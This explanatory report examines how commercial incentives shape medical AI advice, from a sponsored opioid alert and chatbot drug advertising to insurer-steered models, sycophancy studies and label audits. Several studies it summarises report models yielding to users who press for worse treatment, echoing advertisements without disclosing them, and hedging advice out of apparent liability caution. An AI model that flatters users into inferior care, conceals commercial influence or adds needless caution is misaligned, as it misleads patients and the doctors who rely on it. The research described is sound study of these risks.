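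Practice Fusion made electronic health records software that gave doctors alerts and recommendations about individual patients, known as clinical decision support. The company admitted asking an opioid maker for nearly $1 million in return for creating a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The drug maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion had promoted the deal by saying that the extra prescriptions would give the drug maker a good return.

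The government also alleged that Practice Fusion made 13 similar arrangements to promote other drugs. It said drug companies helped choose the medical guidelines behind the alerts and set the criteria for when an alert would appear, and sometimes drafted the wording. The alerts didn't always reflect accepted medical standards. Practice Fusion settled these claims without being found liable.

The $145 million total covers more than the opioid alert. About $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeited proceeds. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, including an unrelated allegation that the company had obtained government certification for its software by hiding missing features. Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal charges on several conditions, including that an independent organization approve any future sponsored alert before doctors see it and that the company publish documents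 about its conduct.

The Practice Fusion case is the clearest proof that someone has bought the criteria of a medical decision tool, because the company admitted the payment, its purpose and the marketers' part in the design. With the cost-based risk score and nH Predict, outsiders have to infer how far money influenced the design, and the companies deny wrongdoing.

The software's alerts followed written rules, not a learned model, so an investigator could compare each rule with the medical guidelines and with the emails about the sponsorship. A sponsor could influence a learned model through the choice of training cases, label or threshold, and no single line of code would reveal it. Investigators would then depend more on contracts and emails.

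It is less clear how much harm the alert did. The U.S. Department of Justice says only that doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after alerts that drug companies had helped to design. Some of the patients who received these prescriptions would have been given the same drug anyway. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to compare these patients with similar patients whose doctors never saw the alert.

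### Chatbots paid for by advertisers

OpenEvidence, one of the most widely used medical chatbots, draws on medical literature to answer doctors' questions for free. MedCity News (2026) reports that it makes money by selling advertisements to drug companies. According to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*, more than 40% of American physicians use it, it supported 18 million consultations in one December, and its annual revenue had reached $100 million. If every month had been as busy as that one, advertisers would have paid about 46 cents per consultation.

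OpenEvidence says in its advertising policy that the system that produces answers and the one that displays advertisements are "fully unconnected," and that it clearly marks each advertisement. If the product works this way, a drug company can buy space near an answer but can't decide the answer's content, which is an important difference from Practice Fusion.

An advertisement could still affect the doctor who reads it. EBSCO's *Are Physicians Easy Prey* compares the arrangement to drug makers' funding of doctors' continuing education, which a *JAMA* article recommended banning about twenty years ago. EBSCO sells a competing product, so it gains if hospitals distrust free ones. Subscriptions avoid the conflict but exclude doctors whose employers won't pay, and some of those doctors may have no other quick way to check the literature.

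OpenEvidence is also moving closer to where doctors write prescriptions. In early December 2026, the company began letting all American hospitals and health systems connect it to their electronic health records for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). If the connected version carries drug advertising, doctors will see it inside the same kind of software that displayed Practice Fusion's alerts. A hospital that pays nothing for the tool also has less bargaining power over advertising.

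Patients may see advertisements too. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it planned to introduce advertising in ChatGPT. By July, an advertising company had told its partners that OpenAI might consider, case by case, campaigns from advertisers such as hospitals, health insurers and makers of consumer medical devices. Horst (2026) noted in *AI Advertising is Coming to Healthcare* that OpenAI's published policy didn't yet reflect this and that OpenAI still banned advertising in several health categories.

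In November, the marketing company WebMD Ignite launched a service, in collaboration with OpenAI, that helps eligible American health systems advertise in ChatGPT. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) says the service includes strategy for particular service lines, such as heart care or orthopaedics. A hospital paid by fee-for-service has the most reason to advertise its most profitable services. A person who asks ChatGPT about knee pain might then see a surgical centre's advertisement before visiting a doctor who would have suggested exercises.

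Such an advertisement could also help someone who needs the operation and doesn't know where to go. The journal comment *Advertising and large language models* accepts that advertising can be compatible with medicine, but warns that patients may mistake commercial influence for expert agreement. It asks how companies should label sponsored material and declare conflicts of interest.

### Does an advertisement change what a model recommends?

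Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested whether drug advertisements change the treatments that AI chatbots recommend. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes their study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. The researchers gave 33 clinical cases written by doctors to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In some runs, they placed a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The patient's details and the treatment options were otherwise the same.

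The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advertisement and 35% without it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. The advertisement described the product but contained no instruction to recommend it.

The size of the effect varied widely between companies. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French-language account of the study, it was more than 20 percentage points for all three Google models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's. Anthropic's three most advanced models in the test showed no clear effect. The study tested the versions available in February 2026, so newer ones may behave differently. The differences between companies suggest that developers can reduce the problem, although the experiment doesn't identify what caused them.

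The advertisements mostly shifted recommendations from one acceptable treatment to another, and didn't clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. A standard test of medical accuracy would therefore miss the effect, since either answer would count as correct.

A choice between acceptable drugs can still matter to whoever pays. For 1,000 patients, the study's figures imply 126 more recommendations of the advertised drug. If that drug cost $500 a month, an equally good alternative cost $50, and doctors followed every recommendation, payers would spend about $680,000 more a year. These prices are invented, and the advertised drug could be the cheaper one, but companies have more reason to advertise expensive drugs.

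Readers would often have no way of knowing that an advertisement had influenced an answer. Only 29.9% of the models' free-text answers mentioned the advertisement. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% in other answers. The models expressed the same confidence in both kinds of answer.

The researchers put the advertisement directly into the text the model received. If OpenEvidence keeps its two systems apart, as it says, its model never receives the advertisements and this result doesn't apply to its answers. The experiment shows what could happen if a company didn't keep them apart, or if promotional text reached the model some other way, such as through a web page it found in a search. Each conversation had only one question, and the researchers didn't study whether anyone's prescription changed.

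Users may be able to undo some of this influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations for non-medical products, also in 12 models. A short request added by the user removed the effect in every model, except when the sponsored products were harmful, a problem that this kind of user education doesn't solve, according to the paper. A patient would also have to know about the technique and suspect it was needed.

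Marketing may influence a model even when nobody buys an advertisement. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models strongly favoured familiar brands over other products with the same active ingredient. The models' choices often differed from what doctors prescribe, and raised spending substantially in a simulation. The favoured products tended to be well known and highly visible online, so the models may have picked up the preference from their training text. Labelling advertisements and keeping them away from the model would not prevent this.

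## Whose interests does a language model serve when it gives medical advice?

A patient with a sore knee could reasonably choose exercises, injections or surgery. A language model that recommends one of them has to weigh pain, risk and cost, even when no advertiser is involved. Developers set the balance between these during training, companies adjust it when they deploy the model, and patients usually see neither step.

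### Where a model's priorities come from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the internet. Its developer chooses and filters the collection but doesn't check every medical opinion in it. If the text recommends surgery more often than exercise for sore knees, the model will probably favour surgery too.

Next, the developer trains the model on human judgements. Contractors write sample answers for it to imitate, and raters choose the better of two answers. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score so that:

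chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 50% if their scores are equal and 73% if A scores one point higher. Further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, so it picks up whatever the raters valued. A small number of people can have a large effect at this stage. Yu and colleagues note that about 40 contractors supplied the judgements for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and that raters preferred its answers to those of a model more than 100 times its size.

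A language model receives its instructions after it has been trained. A company that offers a chatbot usually gives it system instructions that users don't see, and the user then types a prompt. An insurer or a hospital can therefore change a model's advice without retraining it, while a patient controls only the prompt.

### GPT-4 as the doctor and as the insurer

Yu and colleagues used the case of a short, healthy 14-year-old who might take growth hormone to show how much one instruction can change a language model's advice. The boy's hormone level peaked at 8 in a standard test. American doctors usually look for more than 10, while doctors in many other countries accept anything above 7, so whether to treat him is debatable.

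Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) describes how researchers gave GPT-4 a boy's case and told it to act as his doctor, his insurer or his parents. GPT-4 recommended hormone treatment when acting as the doctor, but produced a scientific rationale for refusing it when acting as the insurer.

This shows that GPT-4 is steerable, meaning that instructions can change which party's priorities its answer reflects. It doesn't show that GPT-4 favours doctors or insurers by default, because an answer written for an assigned side doesn't reveal which side the model would favour without one. To find a default, researchers have to present many cases without assigning a side, and repeat each one to see how much the answer varies.

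Steerability still matters to anyone whose insurer uses such a model. Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, said in a talk that a 3% fall in approval rates across the health system could redirect billions of dollars. An insurer might cause a drop that large by rewording the model's system instructions.

### Consistent models and divided doctors

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called VALUEPRISM to look for default priorities in language models. It contains 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. Physicians reviewed 110 candidate cases and rejected 60.

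Each option has tags for four values common in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing the patient's interests against other people's). Twelve models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered every case ten times in the role of an experienced physician. Twenty-five US physicians answered every case once.

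The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70% of their votes. In 82% of cases, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten, and it was no less consistent on the cases where the physicians disagreed.

Because each physician answered only once, the study can't show that a model is more consistent than a single doctor. But a model's consistency matters when many people ask the same model. If doctors split 55 to 45 on a case, 100 such patients who each see a different doctor will divide about 55 to 45 in the recommendation they get, while nearly all of them would probably get the same answer from one model.

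To estimate what lay behind the choices, Chandak and colleagues scored each tag as +1 if the option promotes a value, −1 if it violates the value and 0 otherwise. They then fitted a weight for each value:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum of weight × (option 1's tag − option 2's tag)

Suppose option 1 promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and option 2 does the reverse. With weights of 0.8 for autonomy and 0.3 for beneficence, the log-odds of choosing option 1 are 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 1, which is a probability of about 73%.

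With the weights converted to shares of 100%, autonomy made up 43.7% of the physicians' combined profile, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro. These four models were further from the combined profile than 95% of the individual physicians. The other eight models fell within the physicians' range.

The exact shares depend heavily on how physicians tagged the cases. When other physicians retagged them, the top-ranked value changed for 6 of the 12 models, although GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained furthest from the doctors. OpenAI paid for part of the research, and its model was among the outliers. None of the values in the benchmark concerns anyone's income, so it could detect a bias towards insurers only indirectly, as extra weight on justice.

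### When patients say what they want

A model's default matters less if the model changes its advice once it knows the patient's wishes. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The study was partly meant to supply data for proposed labels that would disclose a model's values. Each model advised on two cases, one about a patient on chemotherapy and the other about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu presented each case either alone or with one of 12 statements of the patient's wishes, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life, for a total of 104 trials. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

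The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. The paper also gives a range of 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit its own index. The choice of model made a bigger difference. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude and Gemini averaged 2.0.

A small shift isn't always a mistake. Some statements, such as those about autonomy, don't clearly call for more or less aggressive care, and they lowered the average. Statements about risk moved the ratings by 31% of the maximum. Chest discomfort may also need the same urgent tests whatever the patient prefers, and no clinician judged how far each recommendation should have moved. The percentages are rough because the study used two cases and ran each trial once. It more usefully shows that a model's claim to have considered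 a patient's wishes is poor evidence that those wishes changed its advice.

Basu tested two prompts as remedies, but neither changed GPT-5.2's average shift by a statistically significant amount. The shift went from 16.7% of the maximum to 14.6% when the model was told to list the patient's values before reasoning, and to 22.9% when it was told to score each treatment against those values.

### When somebody else is typing

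Models can also defer too readily to a preference that may not be the patient's. For *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 cases based on clinical guidance about older adults, children and animals. In each case, a relative or pet owner asks for advice, and sometimes keeps asking for an option that is worse according to the guidance.

The table shows how often the model had given inappropriate advice by its fifth reply, in cases where its first answer to a neutral question was appropriate.

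| Model | User states no preference | User prefers the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 offered an acid-reducing drug for a baby who was only spitting up milk, though it also listed the medical objections. Another AI model graded the responses and may have been too strict. On a subset that two medical trainees also graded, the preference raised the failure rate by 46.7 percentage points according to the AI grader, but by 20.0 and 16.7 points according to the trainees.

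These results are consistent with Basu's once the number of replies is taken into account. Stating a preference for the worse option rarely changed a model's first answer, but persisting could change later answers substantially. All the models except Qwen gave inappropriate advice in only 2% to 8% of first replies. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 7% to 42% after a single follow-up.

Mishra and colleagues then took 112 of the cases about older adults and had either the patient or the patient's adult child ask for the worse option. The preference raised the failure rate by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 points when it came from the child, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the models were protecting the patient, they might have resisted the child more. In conversations with the child, the models asked what the parent wanted, or suggested finding out, in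 only 12.6% of the replies that first went wrong and 17.5% of final replies where the advice had stayed sound.

On this evidence, a chatbot tends to serve its user, and the type of user also affects how it answers. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on mental health cases and found that many answered clinicians as a colleague would, but gave patients and caregivers simpler and more hedged recommendations.

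### Do insurance, income or the organization change the advice?

Several recent experiments varied the patient's circumstances but kept the symptoms the same. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini on a patient with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. These symptoms can be signs of dangerous pressure inside the skull, so they need urgent assessment.

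Poorer patients got more urgent advice. Gemini advised 73% of patients in public housing to go to an emergency room, but only 23% of those from one of the city's nicer areas. Claude gave this advice to every uninsured patient and to 63% of those with private insurance. GPT-5.4-mini's rate varied less, from 87% to 100%. Gemini's rate also varied with postcode alone, from 75.1% for patients from low-income areas to 63.7% for those from high-income areas. Postcode had no reliable effect on the other two models' advice.

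This pattern doesn't suggest that the models favour payers, since emergency visits are expensive. Wong's explanation is that the models treat poorer patients as unable to get a follow-up appointment, which is often true in the United States. But that can't justify sending so few of the wealthier patients to emergency care, because their symptoms were just as dangerous. Gemini rated the danger about equally for everyone, and none of its 2,100 answers to patients who gave a postcode mentioned income, cost or location, so its explanations would not reveal the difference. The experiment covers only one set of symptoms.

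Models can also make a different kind of recommendation to low-income patients. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* examined 136,000 answers from ten models about bowel complaints and found that the odds of a model recommending a mental health assessment were about 1.5 times as high for low-income patients.

In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) tested a use of AI closer to an insurer's. They told GPT-4o, an older model, to act as an insurance company's reviewer with limited resources. It had to approve either a complex tissue transplant or a cheaper skin graft to rebuild a patient's tongue after cancer surgery. They varied the patient's age, sex, race, postcode and other details over 19,900 runs.

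GPT-4o approved the transplant for 60% of 30-year-old White men and 30% of 30-year-old Black men. The results for income were less clear. The average approval rate was 44% for five wealthy postcodes and 36% for five poor ones, but the highest rate, 64%, was for a poor part of Los Angeles. When the prompt stated the patient's social status, GPT-4o approved low-status patients slightly more often on average.

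Most of the gaps disappeared once the prompt included a description of the expected wound and a statement that the transplant would give better function. GPT-4o then approved the transplant for at least 98% of patients in every group defined by age, sex, race or social status, but for only 60% of those with a history of illicit drug use. The added information nearly supplies the answer, but the result still suggests that personal details matter most when a request contains little medical information, which is also when insurers are likely to say that paperwork is missing. The study didn't test GPT-4o in the role of a surgeon on the same patients, so it can't show how much the insurer's role contributed.

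*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how the deploying organization affects a model's advice. It presented 208 ethical dilemmas about rare diseases to 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models chose options that protected the fair use of shared resources 57% to 70% of the time they appeared, more often than options that promoted any other value. For the GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual made the decision as when a committee did.

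However, the researchers didn't give both kinds of decision-maker the same dilemmas. Committees mostly appeared in cases about scarce resources, so the dilemmas themselves may explain much of the difference. A better test would keep the wording of each case the same and change only the line of the system instructions that names the model's operator as a hospital, an insurer or a patients' charity. If the advice changed even though that line contained no orders, the model would be inferring its operator's preferences.

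### The developer's interest in caution

Developers have interests of their own, including avoiding lawsuits. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) studied the effect of a chatbot's advice at a large public hospital in China. For a month in 2025, they offered a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of the patients who booked online with certain doctors, for use before the visit. The comparison covers 11,666 completed visits.

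The chatbot attached a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5% of the time. Offering patients the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Patients who were offered the chatbot used it before only 17% of their visits, so the effect on those who used it was probably about six times as large.

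Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to liability. A developer risks a lawsuit if its model recommends a harmful drug, while patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. The researchers point out that OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among their aims.

The experiment shows that the advice influenced care, but not why the chatbot gave it. A careful doctor who couldn't examine the patient might also suggest a test before a drug. The caution may have served patients too, because Chinese hospitals overprescribe antibiotics and earn much of their income from selling drugs. Total spending didn't change, and the researchers found no sign of worse short-term health, but they don't claim that patients were better off overall.

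### What a model can learn from doctors' corrections

Developers can also train medical AI on the decisions of the doctors who use it. When a doctor rejects a recommendation and does something else, the choice resembles a rater's preference between two answers. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Disagreement* that these overrides are better training data than ordinary ratings, because doctors are experts and the developer can later see what happened to the patient.

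In the paper's main example, a 67-year-old has heart failure. The software recommends that the primary care doctor start the patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces the risk of a hospital stay for heart failure by about 26%. The doctor refers the patient to a cardiologist instead.

The referral makes financial sense under fee-for-service because it leads to more billable visits and less worry about liability, and nobody loses money if treatment starts later. If the clinic is paid for outcomes instead, it earns more by controlling the patient's condition quickly, so the same referral works against its interests.

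The proposed preference model captures this by making the chance of an override depend on the patient, the contract and the doctor's skill:

chance of override = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (V_alternative − V_recommended)))

V is the value of an action for a patient in a given state under a given payment contract. β is larger for more skilled doctors, so their choices follow V more closely.

In an invented example, starting the drug now is worth 2 points to the patient and a referral is worth 1. Fee-for-service adds 2 points to the referral, and outcome-based payment adds 1 point to the drug. With β at 2 for an experienced doctor and 0.8 for a new one, the chances of an override are:

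| | Fee-for-service | Outcome-based payment |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctor | 88% | 2% |
| New doctor | 69% | 17% |

A developer who trained a model only on the fee-for-service records would conclude that a referral is 1 point better than the drug, although it is 1 point worse for the patient. The model would have learned the effect of the payment contract as if it were a medical benefit. This is another case of label choice bias, because the doctor's decision is used as a proxy for the patient's benefit.

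Telling the model which contract applies only partly solves the problem, because referral would still have the highest value under fee-for-service. Singh and colleagues therefore propose checking the trained model against patients' later health and rejecting it if the actions it favours are associated with worse outcomes. They acknowledge that this check needs careful statistics. If doctors refer their sickest patients, referrals will look harmful even when they help.

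Contracts also change medical practice more slowly than the formula suggests. Doctors don't switch habits from patient to patient according to who is paying. A fee-for-service clinic may never have set up the blood tests and pharmacist support that make it easy to start the drug. Contracts may hardly vary within one organization, so a developer would need records from several to separate the effect of payment from medical judgement.

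Some doctors' lack of skill creates a further problem. Suppose 35 of 50 doctors reject the drug because they have never prescribed it. A model that counts every override equally will stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias, and they would prevent it by giving more weight to skilled doctors. But their formula treats a lack of skill as randomness, which moves the chance of an override towards 50% but never above it when the drug is the better choice, so it can't explain why 70% of doctors would avoid a drug that they should prescribe.

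Outcome-based payment can also distort a model's advice. The paper describes an organization that has taught its doctors to refer too few patients. The software learns to suggest fewer referrals, and doctors can't correct the omissions because they don't see them.

All of this is theory so far. Singh and colleagues say that validation is under way but report no results. They work for Altitude, a company that has used clinical AI under outcome-based contracts, and they call such contracts necessary for training a model that serves patients, a conclusion that would favour their employer's business. Their example suggests an alternative, since the recommendation to start the drug came from medical guidelines, not from overrides.

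### Should a model adapt to each party or stay loyal to the patient?

Yu and colleagues consider steerability desirable but say it raises the question of whose values a model should adopt. According to Harvard Magazine, Kohane thinks developers can and should tune models to local laws, norms and economic conditions. The case for adapting models is strongest where several treatments are reasonable and people want different things. A model with one fixed set of priorities would give the same advice to a patient who fears side effects and to one who wants every possible treatment.

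The opposing view borrows from the law on fiduciaries, such as trustees and lawyers, who must put their clients' interests before their own. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe their users this kind of loyalty. It also argues that a developer with a conflict of interest breaches this duty even if no harm follows, and that correcting one bad behaviour doesn't help if the same conflict affects every later decision. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a loyal chatbot would disclose conflicts of interest and might refuse to answer when a conflict was serious enough.

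Much of the disagreement goes away if the rule depends on who receives the advice. An insurer's reviewer can reasonably use a model that applies the insurer's coverage rules, as long as the rules are lawful and the patient's doctor knows the model applies them. A committee that allocates scarce organs has to consider patients other than the one whose case it is reviewing. But a patient who asks a chatbot about treatment can't see its system instructions, and Basu's results suggest that the chatbot's assurances about the patient's values are unreliable. For advice to patients, loyalty seems the better rule, and a model should adapt to the patient rather than to whoever deployed it.

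The main objection to a model that cares only about the patient is that somebody else often pays. Such a model might recommend a $500 drug over a $50 one for a tiny benefit. But a loyal model can still tell the patient the price, and many patients would want to know that the cheaper drug works almost as well. It can also follow the insurer's rules. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that act as patients' advocates, includes a patient who needs a new walker. An agent fails if it doesn't get the walker or if it gets it by an invalid route, for instance without the patient's permission.

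A model can be loyal to a patient without obeying them. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) describes two extremes. In conviction, the developer is in control, and the model presses its own position whatever the user asks for. In compliance, the user is in control, and the model adopts the user's view. A patient who leans towards a poor treatment needs neither. The model should explain the treatment's drawbacks and then leave the decision to the patient.

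Companies can't yet produce this behaviour just by instructing a model to follow it. In the cases about children, Mishra and colleagues told the models to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the parent's wishes. When parents pressed for the worse option, the share of conversations that went wrong fell with this instruction from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and only from 80.8% to 77.2% for Qwen 3 8B.

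## Can audits, label review and disclosure expose a misplaced incentive?

Developers can't guarantee whose interests a medical AI system will serve, so the organizations that buy, use and regulate these systems have to check. Disclosure alone may not be enough. According to Obermeyer, everyone knew that the widely used risk score predicted cost, and hospitals still used it to find sick patients. Researchers discovered the problem only when they compared the scores with the patients' health.

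### How to review a label

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues' *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) turns that comparison into a procedure for hospitals, insurers and regulators. An organization lists the algorithms it uses, screens them for bias, retrains or drops the biased ones, and puts a senior person in charge of repeating the process. Even making the list can take some investigation. In the playbook's running example, a team leader says only that the team's "risk engine" predicts risk, and the reviewer has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts next year's medical spending.

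The playbook is mainly about racial bias. To look for financial incentives too, a reviewer can ask who gains from a poor label and compare payers as well as groups of patients:

1. State the decision that the score serves.
2. Name the ideal target, meaning what the decision-maker most needs to know.
3. Write down the actual label.
4. Ask who gains when the two differ.
5. Compare the score with independent measures of health, by group and by payer.
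6. Retrain the model on a better label, or stop using it.

Suppose a model predicts how many days each new patient in a nursing facility will stay, and staff use the prediction to plan when to discharge the patient. Ideally, the model would predict the day the patient could live safely at home with the help available there, but its actual label is how long past patients stayed. An insurer that receives a fixed sum gains from the predictions if those past stays were too short, and a facility paid by the day gains if they were too long.

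For the fifth step, the reviewers hire therapists who work for neither the insurers nor the facilities. The therapists assess recent patients every few days, even after discharge, until each patient can manage safely at home. This table covers patients with a prediction of 17 days, and all its numbers are invented.

| Patients | Average days stayed | Average days until safe at home |
|---|---|---|
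| Traditional Medicare, living with someone | 17 | 14 |
| Traditional Medicare, living alone | 17 | 16 |
| Medicare Advantage, living with someone | 17 | 19 |
| Medicare Advantage, living alone | 17 | 21 |

The model passes an ordinary accuracy test because every group stayed for the predicted 17 days. But Medicare Advantage members needed five more days than traditional Medicare patients with the same score, and people living alone needed two more than people living with someone. The last column shows that both payers' records are misleading about how long patients needed to stay, because traditional Medicare stays were one to three days too long and Medicare Advantage stays were two to four days too short.

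The developers could now retrain the model on the therapists' dates. If its inputs describe patients' health and homes well enough, it would predict about 14 days for patients like those in the first row and 21 for patients like those in the last. If nobody will pay for the assessments, or if the retrained model still has large gaps, the playbook recommends suspending or abandoning the model.

The choice of health measure needs the same care as the choice of label. Hospitals use a mobility score called 6-Clicks to help decide where patients should go after discharge. Obermeyer and colleagues rate its risk of bias as high, because limited mobility is a bigger problem for people with little income. The therapists in the example therefore consider the help available at home as well as whether the patient can climb stairs. Payment can also affect the therapists' measure. A patient who loses therapy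 on day 17 may recover more slowly, so early discharge could cause some of the Medicare Advantage gap.

The decision also determines which mistakes matter most. The playbook describes a medical centre that worried about its emergency triage score, which depends partly on how many resources a patient will probably use. A first assessment is quick, so missing a critical illness is far worse than assessing someone who turns out to be fine. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they wouldn't want to miss. The score caught those conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients. In a programme with few places, a needless referral is more serious because it takes a place from someone else.

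*A Causal Perspective on Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) examines what such comparisons can prove. Suppose reviewers measure falls after discharge, and falls reflect need in the same way for every group. If one group falls more often than another at the same score, their needs differ. But equal fall rates don't prove equal need, because falls depend partly on chance and can hide a real difference. Equal rates are even less reassuring if falls go unreported more often in one group. A gap in fall rates is therefore stronger evidence of unequal need than equal rates are of equal need, and a reviewer should try several measures before clearing a model.

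Mhasawade and colleagues also warn against fitting a separate model for each group, a common remedy for poor accuracy. If the label is biased, separate models can create unfairness that a single model would have avoided.

### Does a better target help patients?

The strongest test so far of a changed target comes from Washington State. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) studied 9,266 Medicaid patients at Providence health system clinics. The company Waymark offered them help from community health workers, pharmacists, therapists and care coordinators. It couldn't reach everyone, so it had to decide whom to contact first.

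From May to August 2024, all the clinics ranked patients by predicted risk of an acute visit (an emergency visit or hospital stay). In September, one group of clinics switched to ranking them by predicted benefit (how much the programme would reduce their acute visits). The new model estimated this by comparing earlier patients who had taken part with similar ones who hadn't. Both groups of clinics considered only the 30% of patients at highest risk, and the staff who contacted patients didn't know which ranking they were using.

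Ranking patients by predicted risk and by predicted benefit produced very different lists, with only 20.4% overlap in the top third. Patients ranked highest by risk tended to have several chronic conditions and many past acute visits. Those ranked highest by benefit tended to have newer illnesses, medicines that an insurer had refused to cover, or a recent problem such as losing reliable access to food.

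The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other:

effect = (after − before) in the clinics that switched − (after − before) in the clinics that didn't

Before the switch, both groups had about 188 acute visits per 1,000 member-months, where a member-month is one person enrolled for one month. Afterwards, the clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer visits (95% confidence interval 72 to 113) than the 187.5 expected without the switch, a reduction of almost half.

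The subtraction removes lasting differences between the clinics, such as a poorer neighbourhood, and events that affect them all equally, such as a bad flu season. It can't remove a change that happened at only one group of clinics around the time of the switch. This matters because Providence and Waymark chose which clinics would switch, based partly on "operational readiness." A clinic that was ready for a new system may also have been hiring nurses or extending its hours. Patients at the same clinic also share doctors and local events, so the study's 9,266 patients provide far fewer than 9,266 independent comparisons.

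Among lower-risk patients, whom the programme didn't contact, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups of clinics, which counts against this explanation. But these patients probably made fewer acute visits, so a clinic-wide improvement would have been harder to detect among them. The researchers also calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole result if it was associated with both the switch and acute visits by a factor of 1.5, which is a fairly modest association.

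The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The programme engaged 30.7% of the patients, and among them the estimated reduction was 208.4 visits per 1,000 member-months. If nobody else benefited, the reduction across all patients should be about 64 (0.307 × 208.4), but the estimate was 92.4. These estimates are uncertain enough that chance could explain the gap. If the gap is real, patients who never took part account for about 28 of the 92.4 avoided visits, and something else at those clinics must have improved.

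Waymark also had a financial interest in the outcome the new model predicted, a reduction in acute visits. Its contracts with health plans cover its costs out of the savings from fewer emergency visits and hospital stays. All but one of the study's authors work for Waymark and hold stock options. Patients usually benefit from avoiding an emergency, but a patient who stays home without needed treatment also counts as a success. The study measured visits and spending, not symptoms, daily functioning or deaths.

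A benefit label also disadvantages some patients. Those with many long-standing illnesses moved down the list because the programme was less likely to keep them out of hospital, though it might have made their lives easier in other ways. The estimated reduction was 106.1 visits for White patients, 82.4 for Hispanic patients and 64.7 for Black patients, but these differences could be due to chance.

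A model can predict benefit to the payer. *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy* (DuBard and Jackson, 2018) describes North Carolina's "Impactability Score," which predicts how much money care management could save on each patient. A reviewer should therefore ask who receives the predicted benefit.

The Washington study is still encouraging. Clinics using the benefit model had fewer acute visits, even though that model was 80% accurate and the risk model was 92% accurate on an easier task. A trial that randomly assigned clinics and surveyed patients about their health would show how much of the improvement came from the new target.

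### Auditing what happens after the score

A label review covers only the score. EviCore's "dial" could raise denials without changing any predictions, so an auditor also needs to know how the company uses the score.

| What to record | What an auditor could find |
|---|---|
| Each threshold, when it changed and who approved it | Whether denials rose after a threshold change or after a change in patients |
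| Which cases went to a reviewer, and for how long | Whether some payers' or groups' requests face more review, and whether reviewers had time to read the file |
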